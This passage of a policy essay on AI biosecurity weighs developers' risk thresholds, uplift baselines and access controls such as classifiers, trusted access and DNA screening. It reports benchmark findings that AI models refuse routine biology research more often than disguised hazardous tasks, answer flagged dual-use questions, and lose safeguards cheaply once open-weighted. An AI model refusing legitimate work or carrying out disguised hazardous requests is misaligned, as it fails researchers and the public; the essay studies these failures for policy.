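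The companies' frameworks also address different scales of harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

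OpenAI still judges the help that a novice gets relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Its Frontier Governance Framework repeats this wording from the Preparedness Framework. The baseline could change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

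A control group with ordinary search and no AI is a fair stand-in for 2021, although its members can also read everything published since. Anthropic gives 2023 as an example, and a control group matching that year would also need a chatbot as good as GPT-4, which was among the best models at the time.

Anthropic also changed its higher threshold in May 2026, with the stated aim "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. If that account is right, the new threshold looks harder to meet. A model that made such a team much faster without replacing a leading specialist could have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one.

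### Where the newest models stand

OpenAI's most recent decision concerns GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology and drug development model that it released to approved organizations on 30 October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. It differs in which requests it refuses and who may use it. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical.

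On a test of hazardous biological knowledge that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. With no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%. Since the two models have identical parameters, the 15-point gap almost certainly reflects a difference in refusals, not in knowledge. A developer that looked only at Astra's score would have underestimated the model's knowledge.

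OpenAI deals with this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. For GPT-Rosalind-6 the result was 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicating High capability. With this adjustment, the model passed the High mark on three of four evaluations.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations and, judging by their names, all test the model alone. The definition of High refers to how much a novice gains over the tools of 2021, but no novices with such tools took part, so OpenAI is inferring uplift from capability. OpenAI acknowledges that these tests cover specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause harm.

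OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A High rating therefore means that OpenAI is no longer confident that there is no uplift, even if nobody has demonstrated any. This is a sensible rule for an early warning, but the rating is easy to misread as a finding of uplift.

*CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as having probably crossed the lower threshold, on the grounds that it provides specific, usable information that saves even experts a lot of time. That is good evidence that the model helps experts, but the lower threshold is about people with basic technical backgrounds, who might be unable to use advice that saves an expert time.

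The Hindustan Times also reports details from Anthropic's own tests that point the other way. When experts proposed an unworkable idea, the models often developed it enthusiastically instead of telling them to try something else. One evaluator said that some steps Mythos suggested would guarantee failure.

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (July 2026) that the company had not reached its critical level, citing tests that Google runs throughout development. She added that the company would not launch a model that reached the level unless it had appropriate protections. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. A review on Substack, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest revision but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

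### When the baseline moves

OpenAI's tools of 2021 are a fixed baseline, which stays the same as models improve. A *moving baseline* is whatever people can already use when the next model is ready. The choice of baseline matters because small gains accumulate. Suppose novices succeed at some task 4% of the time with search alone, and each of five releases raises the success rate by 20% relative to the previous release.

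| Tool | Success rate | Gain over the previous tool, in points | Multiple of the rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 4.0% | – | 1 |
| First model | 4.8% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Second model | 5.8% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Third model | 6.9% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Fourth model | 8.3% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Fifth model | 10.0% | 1.7 | 2.5 |

No single step looks large, but together they multiply the success rate by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The steps are also nearly impossible to measure individually, because by the same sample-size formula a trial would need about 8,100 people per group to detect the first step and 3,700 to detect the last. Detecting the whole rise from 4% to 10% would take about 220 per group. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor will almost always find no significant difference, even as the success rate keeps rising.

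This could happen quickly. The Hindustan Times reports that four new frontier models with better biological capabilities appeared in the six months that Active Site took to publish its results. At that rate, five releases would take less than eight months.

Google uses both kinds of baseline. For its thresholds, it compares a model with a world without generative AI, but it may consider what other public models can do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a similarly capable model with few protections is already available. If every developer followed this rule, they could all end up judging their own releases against the least protected model on the market.

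There is still a good case against relying only on a fixed baseline. A company controls only its own releases, so if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model protects nobody and deprives legitimate users. Anthropic similarly argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

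A fixed baseline also becomes less informative over time. Once models have clearly passed a threshold based on 2021 tools, nearly every later flagship will pass it too, even one that adds nothing to its predecessor. If laboratories, suppliers and health services have improved their defences since 2021, a comparison with that year's tools will also overstate the danger unless the analyst accounts for those improvements.

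A fixed baseline is right for deciding how much protection this generation of models needs, because the public faces the total risk, not just the risk added by the latest model. A moving baseline can show whether holding back a particular model would achieve anything, but only if an attacker could get the same help from a competitor's model and will still be able to next year. An open-weight model that people have downloaded will still be available then, but a hosted model may no longer give the same help, since its developer can tighten the safeguards. A company that uses only a moving baseline may judge the added risk of every release correctly and still contribute to a total risk that nobody would have approved.

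### The sceptics and the precautionary case

Peppin and colleagues set out the sceptical position most fully in late 2024. They argue that claiming AI increases biological risk requires a detailed account of how it would do so and a sound test of that account, and that the research offered neither. They reviewed four studies of chatbots as a source of information for attacks. Only three had compared a model with the internet, and none of those had shown a statistically significant increase. One, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" but gave too little detail to judge its significance.

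Their best argument is that information is only an early link in the chain, and they knew of no study that had connected better information to success at the later stages. They recommend studying the whole chain and paying more attention to AI tools made specifically for biology than to every general-purpose model.

Since then, Zhang and colleagues have found large gains on written questions, and Amazon has found material uplift in radiological planning. In the laboratory, however, Active Site's trial gave the sceptics their best support so far. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the study, told the Hindustan Times that the results should temper concern about people with no scientific background. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (September 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina accepts that AI helps people acquire knowledge faster, but expects physical work with pathogens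 to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a historian of weapons programmes, says that a person who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad, which the Hindustan Times calls the paradox of uplift. This problem explains much about the 2025 trials. It should matter less as models improve, and Torres says that newer ones seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong answers.

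Nobody can lawfully supply all the evidence that sceptics ask for. According to the Hindustan Times, developing components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. A Microsoft team that had designed modified genetic sequences on a computer was warned that others might see making them as weapons development, and it did not make any. If governments waited for proof of every step, they might not act until after an attack.

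Amodei's argument for precaution is that renting a powerful model gives intelligence to malicious people of average ability. There may be many of them, and if killing millions becomes easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The rarity of past attacks is only partly reassuring, because a capable model could supply the skill that people with the motive have usually lacked.

The argument is strongest when the probability is small and the harm is enormous. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and a model raises the chance of such an attack by 1 in 10,000 each year. That is an expected 100 additional deaths a year, but no trial could detect such a small change in probability. A null result from 153 novices therefore gives little reassurance about a catastrophe, even if it is good evidence that most novices will fail.

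Critics can fairly reply that this calculation will justify almost anything if one chooses the numbers freely. The 1 in 10,000 is invented, as any other figure would be. Restrictions can also lead to deaths if they slow useful work. Jetelina lists faster vaccine development and better diagnosis among the benefits of AI in biology. If a restriction caused a one-year delay in a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, it would cancel ten years of the benefit in this example.

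How much evidence a government should demand depends on the measure it is considering. The precautionary side has the better case for measures that are narrow, easy to reverse and impose little burden, such as withholding a hosted model's most hazardous biological answers until somebody has tested them. For measures that would deny useful models to large numbers of people, the sceptics are right to ask for more than a high test score and a frightening scenario. A follow-up trial that Active Site has planned for later in 2026 may provide some of that evidence.

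## What access controls should restrict

When critics objected to what chatbots had told users, OpenAI and Google replied that the information was already public. The same reasoning applies to access controls, because if any search engine returns a fact, a chatbot that refuses to state it inconveniences honest users and barely delays anyone who intends to misuse it.

### Refusing what anyone can find

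Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for the same textbook fact, and ten of them want to cause harm. If the chatbot refuses, everyone spends two minutes finding the fact with a search engine instead. The refusal delays the ten by a combined 20 minutes without stopping any of them, and everyone else loses about 33,000 hours.

The argument works because every user can turn to search instead. It fails when search is much worse than the chatbot. Someone whose experiment keeps failing may find no page about her problem, and could lose months or give up. A refusal is then an equally serious setback for honest and dishonest users, but the developer can verify the honest ones and help them another way. An attacker who can't pass that check has no equally good alternative.

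Search engines help least when people must combine sources or diagnose a failure. Models can therefore reasonably state an isolated fact because it is public, but public availability is a poor reason for them to select and combine information or troubleshoot for a user. Developers also have to consider whole conversations, because many small answers can together give as much help as one large answer.

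### A graded rule

Three properties of an answer show how far it goes beyond search results. *Specificity* is how exact it is. An answer that gives a temperature and a time is more specific than "yeast works slowly in the cold." *Completeness* is how much of the choosing, ordering and combining of information it does for the user. Even a one-line answer can do much of this, for example by naming the most reliable of twenty methods. *Tailoring* is how closely it fits one person's materials, skills and problems.

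In fields where one success could kill many people, a developer could use these properties to decide how to respond. The properties don't matter for harmless subjects like baking bread.

| Request in a hazardous field | What a search engine provides | Response to the public | Response to a vetted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact or general explanation | Nearly all of it | Answer | Answer |
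| An overview of published research | The sources, but not the synthesis | Answer without working details | Answer |
| Exact details of one step | Sometimes the answer, after a long search | Refuse unless plainly harmless | Answer if it fits the approved project |
| The best method, or a complete procedure | Scattered parts | Refuse | Answer if it fits the project, and keep a record |
| A diagnosis of the user's own failed attempt | Lists of common causes | Refuse | Answer if it fits the project, and keep a record |

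Ordinary laboratory techniques complicate this rule, because students and weapon makers may use the same ones. Refusing all detailed questions about cell culture would rule out help with much of biology. A workable rule has to depend on what the user is trying to make, and allow answers about common techniques unless the conversation connects them with a dangerous goal.

The rule also works better for restricting novices than experts. Withholding complete and tailored help leaves a novice far from success, but a specific answer can help an expert who lacks one exact detail as much as a full procedure helps a novice. The table therefore restricts specific details even when they are provided one at a time.

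*CyberDualEval* (2026) applies a similar idea to software attacks. The benchmark has 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities, each with three phases: analysing the weakness, demonstrating it and writing a working exploit. Its Task Weaponization Score measures how much an answer reduces the remaining effort needed for misuse. By this standard, the tested models did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. A biological version would be harder to build, because nobody can safely check whether a pathogen works the way a computer can check an exploit.

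### What developers restrict now

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the clearest public account of a biology policy. The policy divides requests into clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign and clearly benign. When the classifier detects a clearly harmful or dual-use request, it sends the request to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology. It also diverts some very likely benign requests as a safety margin. Since August, Fable 5 has answered many more questions about health, clinical work and biology education, but dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

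Both this policy and the graded rule allow the public general explanations, but this policy restricts professional work largely by subject. A narrow virology question may therefore be treated the same as a request for a full protocol. Classifiers can recognize subjects more easily than degrees of help, but restricting by subject blocks more legitimate work.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people can use that model to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. This distinction within cybersecurity is closer to a graded rule, since it depends on how near the answer brings someone to a usable attack.

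Diverting a request to a weaker model is less restrictive than refusing it, because an honest user still gets some help. It protects the public only if the second model is less capable in the restricted field or has safeguards of its own. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, without safeguards, scored 82.6% on a protein design test, while Mythos 5.1, which belongs to the more capable and more restricted Mythos series, scored 79.1%. Protein design is a legitimate research skill and the test does not measure danger, but the scores show that a new model in a lower series can outperform an older one in a higher series.

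### Models that flag a question and answer it anyway

Developers can publish a sensible policy that their models don't follow. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts assembled 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The questions are realistic and could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests.

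Scale tested about 30 leading models on dual-use questions. On average, the models answered about 50% correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They often rated the seriousness of the dual-use concern differently from the experts. They usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dual-use.

Answering a question after flagging it isn't necessarily a mistake, because much of chemistry is dual-use and a model that refused all of it would be useless to chemists. The more worrying result is that refusals weren't clearly linked to the balance of risk and benefit. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency".

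Sehwag also described the benchmark as a way to study how much uplift a novice can get. As reported, though, the tests involved models working alone, so the results can guide safeguards but don't measure uplift.

### The controls compared

Most developers use several controls at once, because each depends on different information.

| Control | Information it uses | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
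| Trained refusal | The conversation so far | Hazards the model doesn't recognize | Refused research questions |
| Safety classifier | Prompts and answers | Hazards its rules don't cover | False alarms |
| Conversation and account review | Patterns of use over time | Activity on other companies' services | Privacy and staff time |
| Filtering of training data | Documents, before training | What the model can infer or look up | Lost knowledge for every user |
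| Limits on search tools | Search queries and the pages they return | What the model already knows | Poorer literature reviews |
| Trusted access | The user's identity, organization and project | Misuse by approved people | Delay and exclusion |

### Trained refusal and safety classifiers

A developer can train a model to decline some requests, or run a separate classifier that blocks them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) examined which of the two was responsible for refusals by giving 107 biology tasks to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some models ran in more than one software environment, which made 16 configurations.

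Sixty-one of the tasks were routine analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 were fictional requests that looked like ordinary research but contained a hazard detectable only through careful analysis. Across configurations, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

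The test is harsher than everyday use because many routine tasks sounded alarming and the hazardous ones were written to sound ordinary. Wintermute and colleagues also don't count every refusal of a routine task as an error, since some of that work is dual-use. Still, the refusal rates for the two sets rose and fell together across configurations, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the safeguards responded mainly to how a request sounded.

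Most refusals came from the companies' classifiers. For GPT-5.5, the classifier blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model. The model itself declined another 4%, or about 7% of the tasks it received.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. They see some promise in letting models reason about risk, but their figures only weakly support this. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks when asked to judge them, up from 13% when asked to do the work. In one configuration, GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks reached 20% of the total. Judging safety seems to have made GPT-5.5 much more likely to refuse legitimate research and only slightly better at identifying real hazards, although the researchers call these estimates preliminary.

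A second benchmark, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein design questions. The questions in each set differed mainly in the protein concerned. One involved a harmless human protein, another a protein from a more dangerous organism, and the third a protein from the most tightly regulated group. Each model received every question five times, and the models' overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

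A high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model distinguishes well between safe and risky requests. To measure that ability, Weidener and colleagues use a statistic called Youden's J:

**J = refusal rate on dual-use questions − refusal rate on benign questions**

A model that refuses 95% of both dual-use and benign questions scores 0, while one that refuses 80% of the dual-use questions and 5% of the benign ones scores 0.75. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score in the study, 0.787, although six other models refused more questions overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use questions, so it must have refused more benign ones.

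A weakness of J as a measure of safety is that it counts every refusal of a dual-use question as a success, although these questions described legitimate research. A vetted vaccine laboratory would want answers to many of them. J therefore measures whether a model distinguishes between levels of risk, and developers still have to decide how the model should respond to each level.

Weidener and colleagues separately wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, while three refused about 1% of the time. Refusal rates sometimes differed greatly between models from the same company. GPT-5.5 refused every time, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 10.7% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the time, and its smaller Flash Lite refused 45.3%. Weaker models may need less protection, but a company's policy for its best model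 is evidently a poor guide to how its other models handle such requests.

False refusals do more harm when an agent works through many steps, because a single refusal can end the whole task. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a false refusal, the agent finishes about 60% of its tasks. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein design task.

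A developer can greatly reduce the number of requests it blocks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people in other fields could use it while work on the classifier continued. It then rewrote the classifier's "constitution" (the rules that separate allowed from restricted content), consulted experts about the changes, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

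Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement doesn't include a rate of missed requests to compare with the 85%. If the miss rate stayed the same, most of the original blocking added no safety. If it rose, the new classifier is more convenient for users but somewhat less protective. Developers should publish both error rates, because they can improve one by letting the other get worse.

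Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million biology questions come from people planning harm, and a classifier blocks 95% of those questions and 1% of the others. It blocks 95 questions from people planning harm and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a thousand blocked questions comes from someone planning harm. A block can limit what a person learns, but it is very weak evidence that the person is dangerous.

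### Reviewing conversations and accounts

Reviewers can combine many weak signals by looking at a whole conversation or an account's history. They can learn much more from months of questions that move steadily towards a dangerous result, asked by a customer who has hidden where she works, than from a single question about a laboratory method.

Anthropic acted on such a pattern in the biological cases it disclosed in September 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that two of the five cases involved attempts to enhance dangerous viruses, which scientists also do to understand how pandemics start. Anthropic concluded that safe access to such material requires information about accounts and institutions, and that companies must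 keep some user data to identify misuse.

Access controls that rely on monitoring reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, which could deter a drug company with valuable secrets. It is introducing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which automatically monitors prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems. Anthropic then doesn't hold the data, but it relies more on automatic checks.

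Account review also covers only what people do with a company's own models, not what they ask a competitor's model, read in a library or do in a laboratory. Reviewers need time to recognize a pattern, so they may not close an account until the user has learned something useful from the answers.

### Filtering what models learn and look up

Developers can also leave hazardous documents out of the training data. Unlike the other controls, this happens before anyone uses the model. A model that never learned a fact can't repeat it, though it may infer it from related knowledge.

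The most prominent recent proposal of this kind concerns biological data, not text. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports on a February paper in the journal *Science* in which more than 100 researchers endorsed access rules like those for medical records. They want most biological data to stay open and would restrict only a small set of new pathogen data that could substantially raise the risk of misuse. They are mainly concerned about models trained on genetic sequences, not consumer chatbots.

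Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who co-wrote the paper, says that some developers already choose to leave virology data out of training. But if the data stay public, someone else can train a model on them. Access rules at the source would address this, though they can't recall data that people have already copied. Developers also lack an expert-backed framework for deciding which data sets are dangerous, so each company makes its own choice.

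For general chatbots, filtering training data conflicts with trusted access. Anthropic and OpenAI each offer two versions of the same underlying model, one for the public and a less restricted one for approved scientists. That works only if the underlying model has the knowledge. A developer that filters virology out of the training data also removes that knowledge for vaccine researchers, unless it trains a second model for them.

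A search tool can also restore much of what filtering removed. If a chatbot can browse the web, it can read a document that its developer excluded from training and include the contents in its answer. A developer that relies on filtering therefore also has to control what the model looks up, perhaps by blocking certain pages or running a classifier on what the tool returns.

The public-availability argument is strongest for a single page, because a user can open it herself. It is weaker for a research agent that reads fifty pages, resolves their contradictions and writes a protocol. Limits on search tools should therefore depend mainly on what the agent produces from its sources. Blocking whole subjects would make literature reviews worse for honest users and would not affect what the model learned in training.

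### Trusted access

Trusted access programmes try to separate legitimate scientists from other users by checking who they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such programmes and also monitor accounts, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Anthropic was already exempting some users from its biological safeguards in 2025, after checking by hand that their organizations were legitimate, followed its policies and protected information properly.

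OpenAI now has two levels of access to its models for biology research. At the first level, it offers its main models to vetted organizations for life sciences work, and applicants must describe their organization and what they plan to do (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). The second level covers its most capable biology models, the GPT-Rosalind series. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* announced the first model in the series as a research preview in April 2026, and eligible organizations worldwide have been able to apply since September.

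Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to approved researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Mythos scored 75.3% on a broad test of scientific research by agents, while the public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards therefore lower performance only slightly across science, but they probably lower it much more in biology, where they intervene most often.

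Governments are becoming involved too. Anthropic developed its biology programme in partnership with the US government. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says the lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to Gemini and specialized science models. Programmes like these can give defenders better tools than attackers have, the stated aim of OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

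Vetting can miss people who are both qualified and dangerous. The army laboratory that employed the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed any legitimacy check. Approval should therefore cover a particular project rather than everything an organization's staff may want to ask, and reviewers should keep monitoring the account afterwards.

Institutions are also easier to verify than individuals. A large drug company can supply biosafety records and security policies that a small laboratory in a poor country may not have. Scientists who build their work around a restricted model can also lose access through decisions they can't influence. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organizations only after the government approved.

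Some critics also object to private companies deciding who qualifies. *Твърде опасен за хората?*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian account of a *TIME* report, quotes Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who compares this to letting companies decide how much pollution may enter drinking water. His objection is fair for the most capable models, where a company both sells access and judges the risk. A public body could set minimum vetting standards and hear appeals without approving every user itself.

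### What developers cannot control

All the controls that operate while a model is in use work only while the developer hosts the model. Once people can download an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor conversations, update a classifier or close an account. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and "pretty trivial".

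The gap in ability between open and closed models is now small enough to weaken other controls. Guerra describes the open models her team tested as "quite comparable" to frontier models, the most capable available. If an attacker can get nearly the same help from a downloaded model, a hosted model's refusals mostly affect honest customers. Refusals still deny the attacker some help if the hosted model is clearly better at the hazardous task. General benchmarks can't show whether it is, so researchers should compare open and closed models directly on tasks related to misuse.

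Restricting hosted models can also give suppliers and governments time to improve other defences. If an open model will match today's best hosted model in six months, restrictions delay general access to that level of capability by six months. If suppliers and governments don't use that time, the restrictions only postpone the risk.

The RefusalBench results show how unevenly companies protect the open models they or others host. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused about 1% of the requests that careful models should refuse, while Kimi K2.6 refused all of them. But Kimi's refusals may not survive once someone else controls the model, so an open release should be judged mainly by what the model can do without them.

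Limits on the largest chatbots also don't cover smaller, specialized tools. The Hindustan Times notes that a relatively small model can design viruses that infect bacteria if its developer trains it on detailed biological data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes managing access to such tools directly.

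AI developers can't control search engines. A search company could rank a hazardous page lower or decline to summarize it with AI, but the page would remain online, and removing every dual-use paper would destroy much of the scientific record. This is one reason for chatbots not to refuse requests for isolated public facts. Journals and databases are better placed to restrict dangerous details, because they can decide before publication whether to make them public.

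### Screening DNA orders

Some controls work regardless of where a person got her information. Companies that make DNA to order can compare a requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening can stop an order whether the buyer learned what to ask for from a chatbot, a search engine or a university course. It also works against users of open-weight models, whom AI developers can't monitor.

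Gene synthesis screening restricts access to materials. RAND includes it in the second part of a four-part strategy: managing access to information, keeping materials from people who would misuse them, detecting misuse early, and responding to attacks quickly enough to identify and deter those responsible. Guerra argues for "friction along the entire pathway" because any single safeguard may fail.

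Screening does nothing about chemical or radiological weapons, or about someone who already has a dangerous organism. Bettelheim and Owens report that scientists have warned that AI could also design sequences that screening software fails to recognize. Screening systems will have to improve along with the models, and checks on customers will matter more if checks on sequences become less reliable.

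At the end of 2025, no US federal law required every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Under a 2024 White House framework, scientists with federal grants were to buy from suppliers that screen, but a presidential order of May 2025 instructed officials to revise or replace it. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2024. Rules like these don't prevent a customer with private money from buying from a supplier that chooses not to screen.

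Screening all DNA orders should take priority over having chatbots refuse a wider range of questions. A false alarm in screening affects one order, which a person can review, and legitimate customers can usually explain what they need. A classifier that blocks a whole subject interrupts far more people, most of whom had no intention of ordering DNA.

### The cost to research

Scientists object that the present restrictions slow work that would protect people from disease. Harmful and beneficial research do overlap. Anthropic cites live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a blood pressure medicine that scientists developed after studying toxic components of snake venom. A safeguard that reacts to every mention of a pathogen or toxin would obstruct both kinds of medical research.

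The companies accept part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers because Anthropic was diverting biology and chemistry questions to an older model. The company had advertised the new model's value for drug discovery, but users in that field couldn't use its full capabilities.

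James Diggans, a vice president at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told *TIME* that refusals of some questions about viruses are frustrating but the right decision, according to Vesti.bg. His view carries some weight because his industry deals with both the benefits and the risks of synthetic biology. The fuller argument for such refusals is that a developer can loosen a restriction within weeks, as Anthropic did, but nobody can take back instructions that have already helped an attacker.

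That reply justifies a cautious launch better than a permanent block. Every month of restriction further hinders researchers, and a company that is little affected may be slow to ease the restrictions. METR points out that building safeguards early also helps, because companies can then use tests and customer feedback to reduce false refusals. A developer could also set a date for reviewing each broad block, and lift the block then unless new evidence shows that the blocked answers add something dangerous to what a search engine provides.

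The objection that access controls hold back legitimate research is strongest where trusted access is slow or unavailable. A graduate student, for example, may be unable to use a restricted model that a large company can use. A developer that withholds detailed help from the public should offer an approval process that small laboratories can realistically complete, and should publish how long decisions take and how many applicants it rejects. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the restriction mainly blocks attackers or scientists without influential employers.
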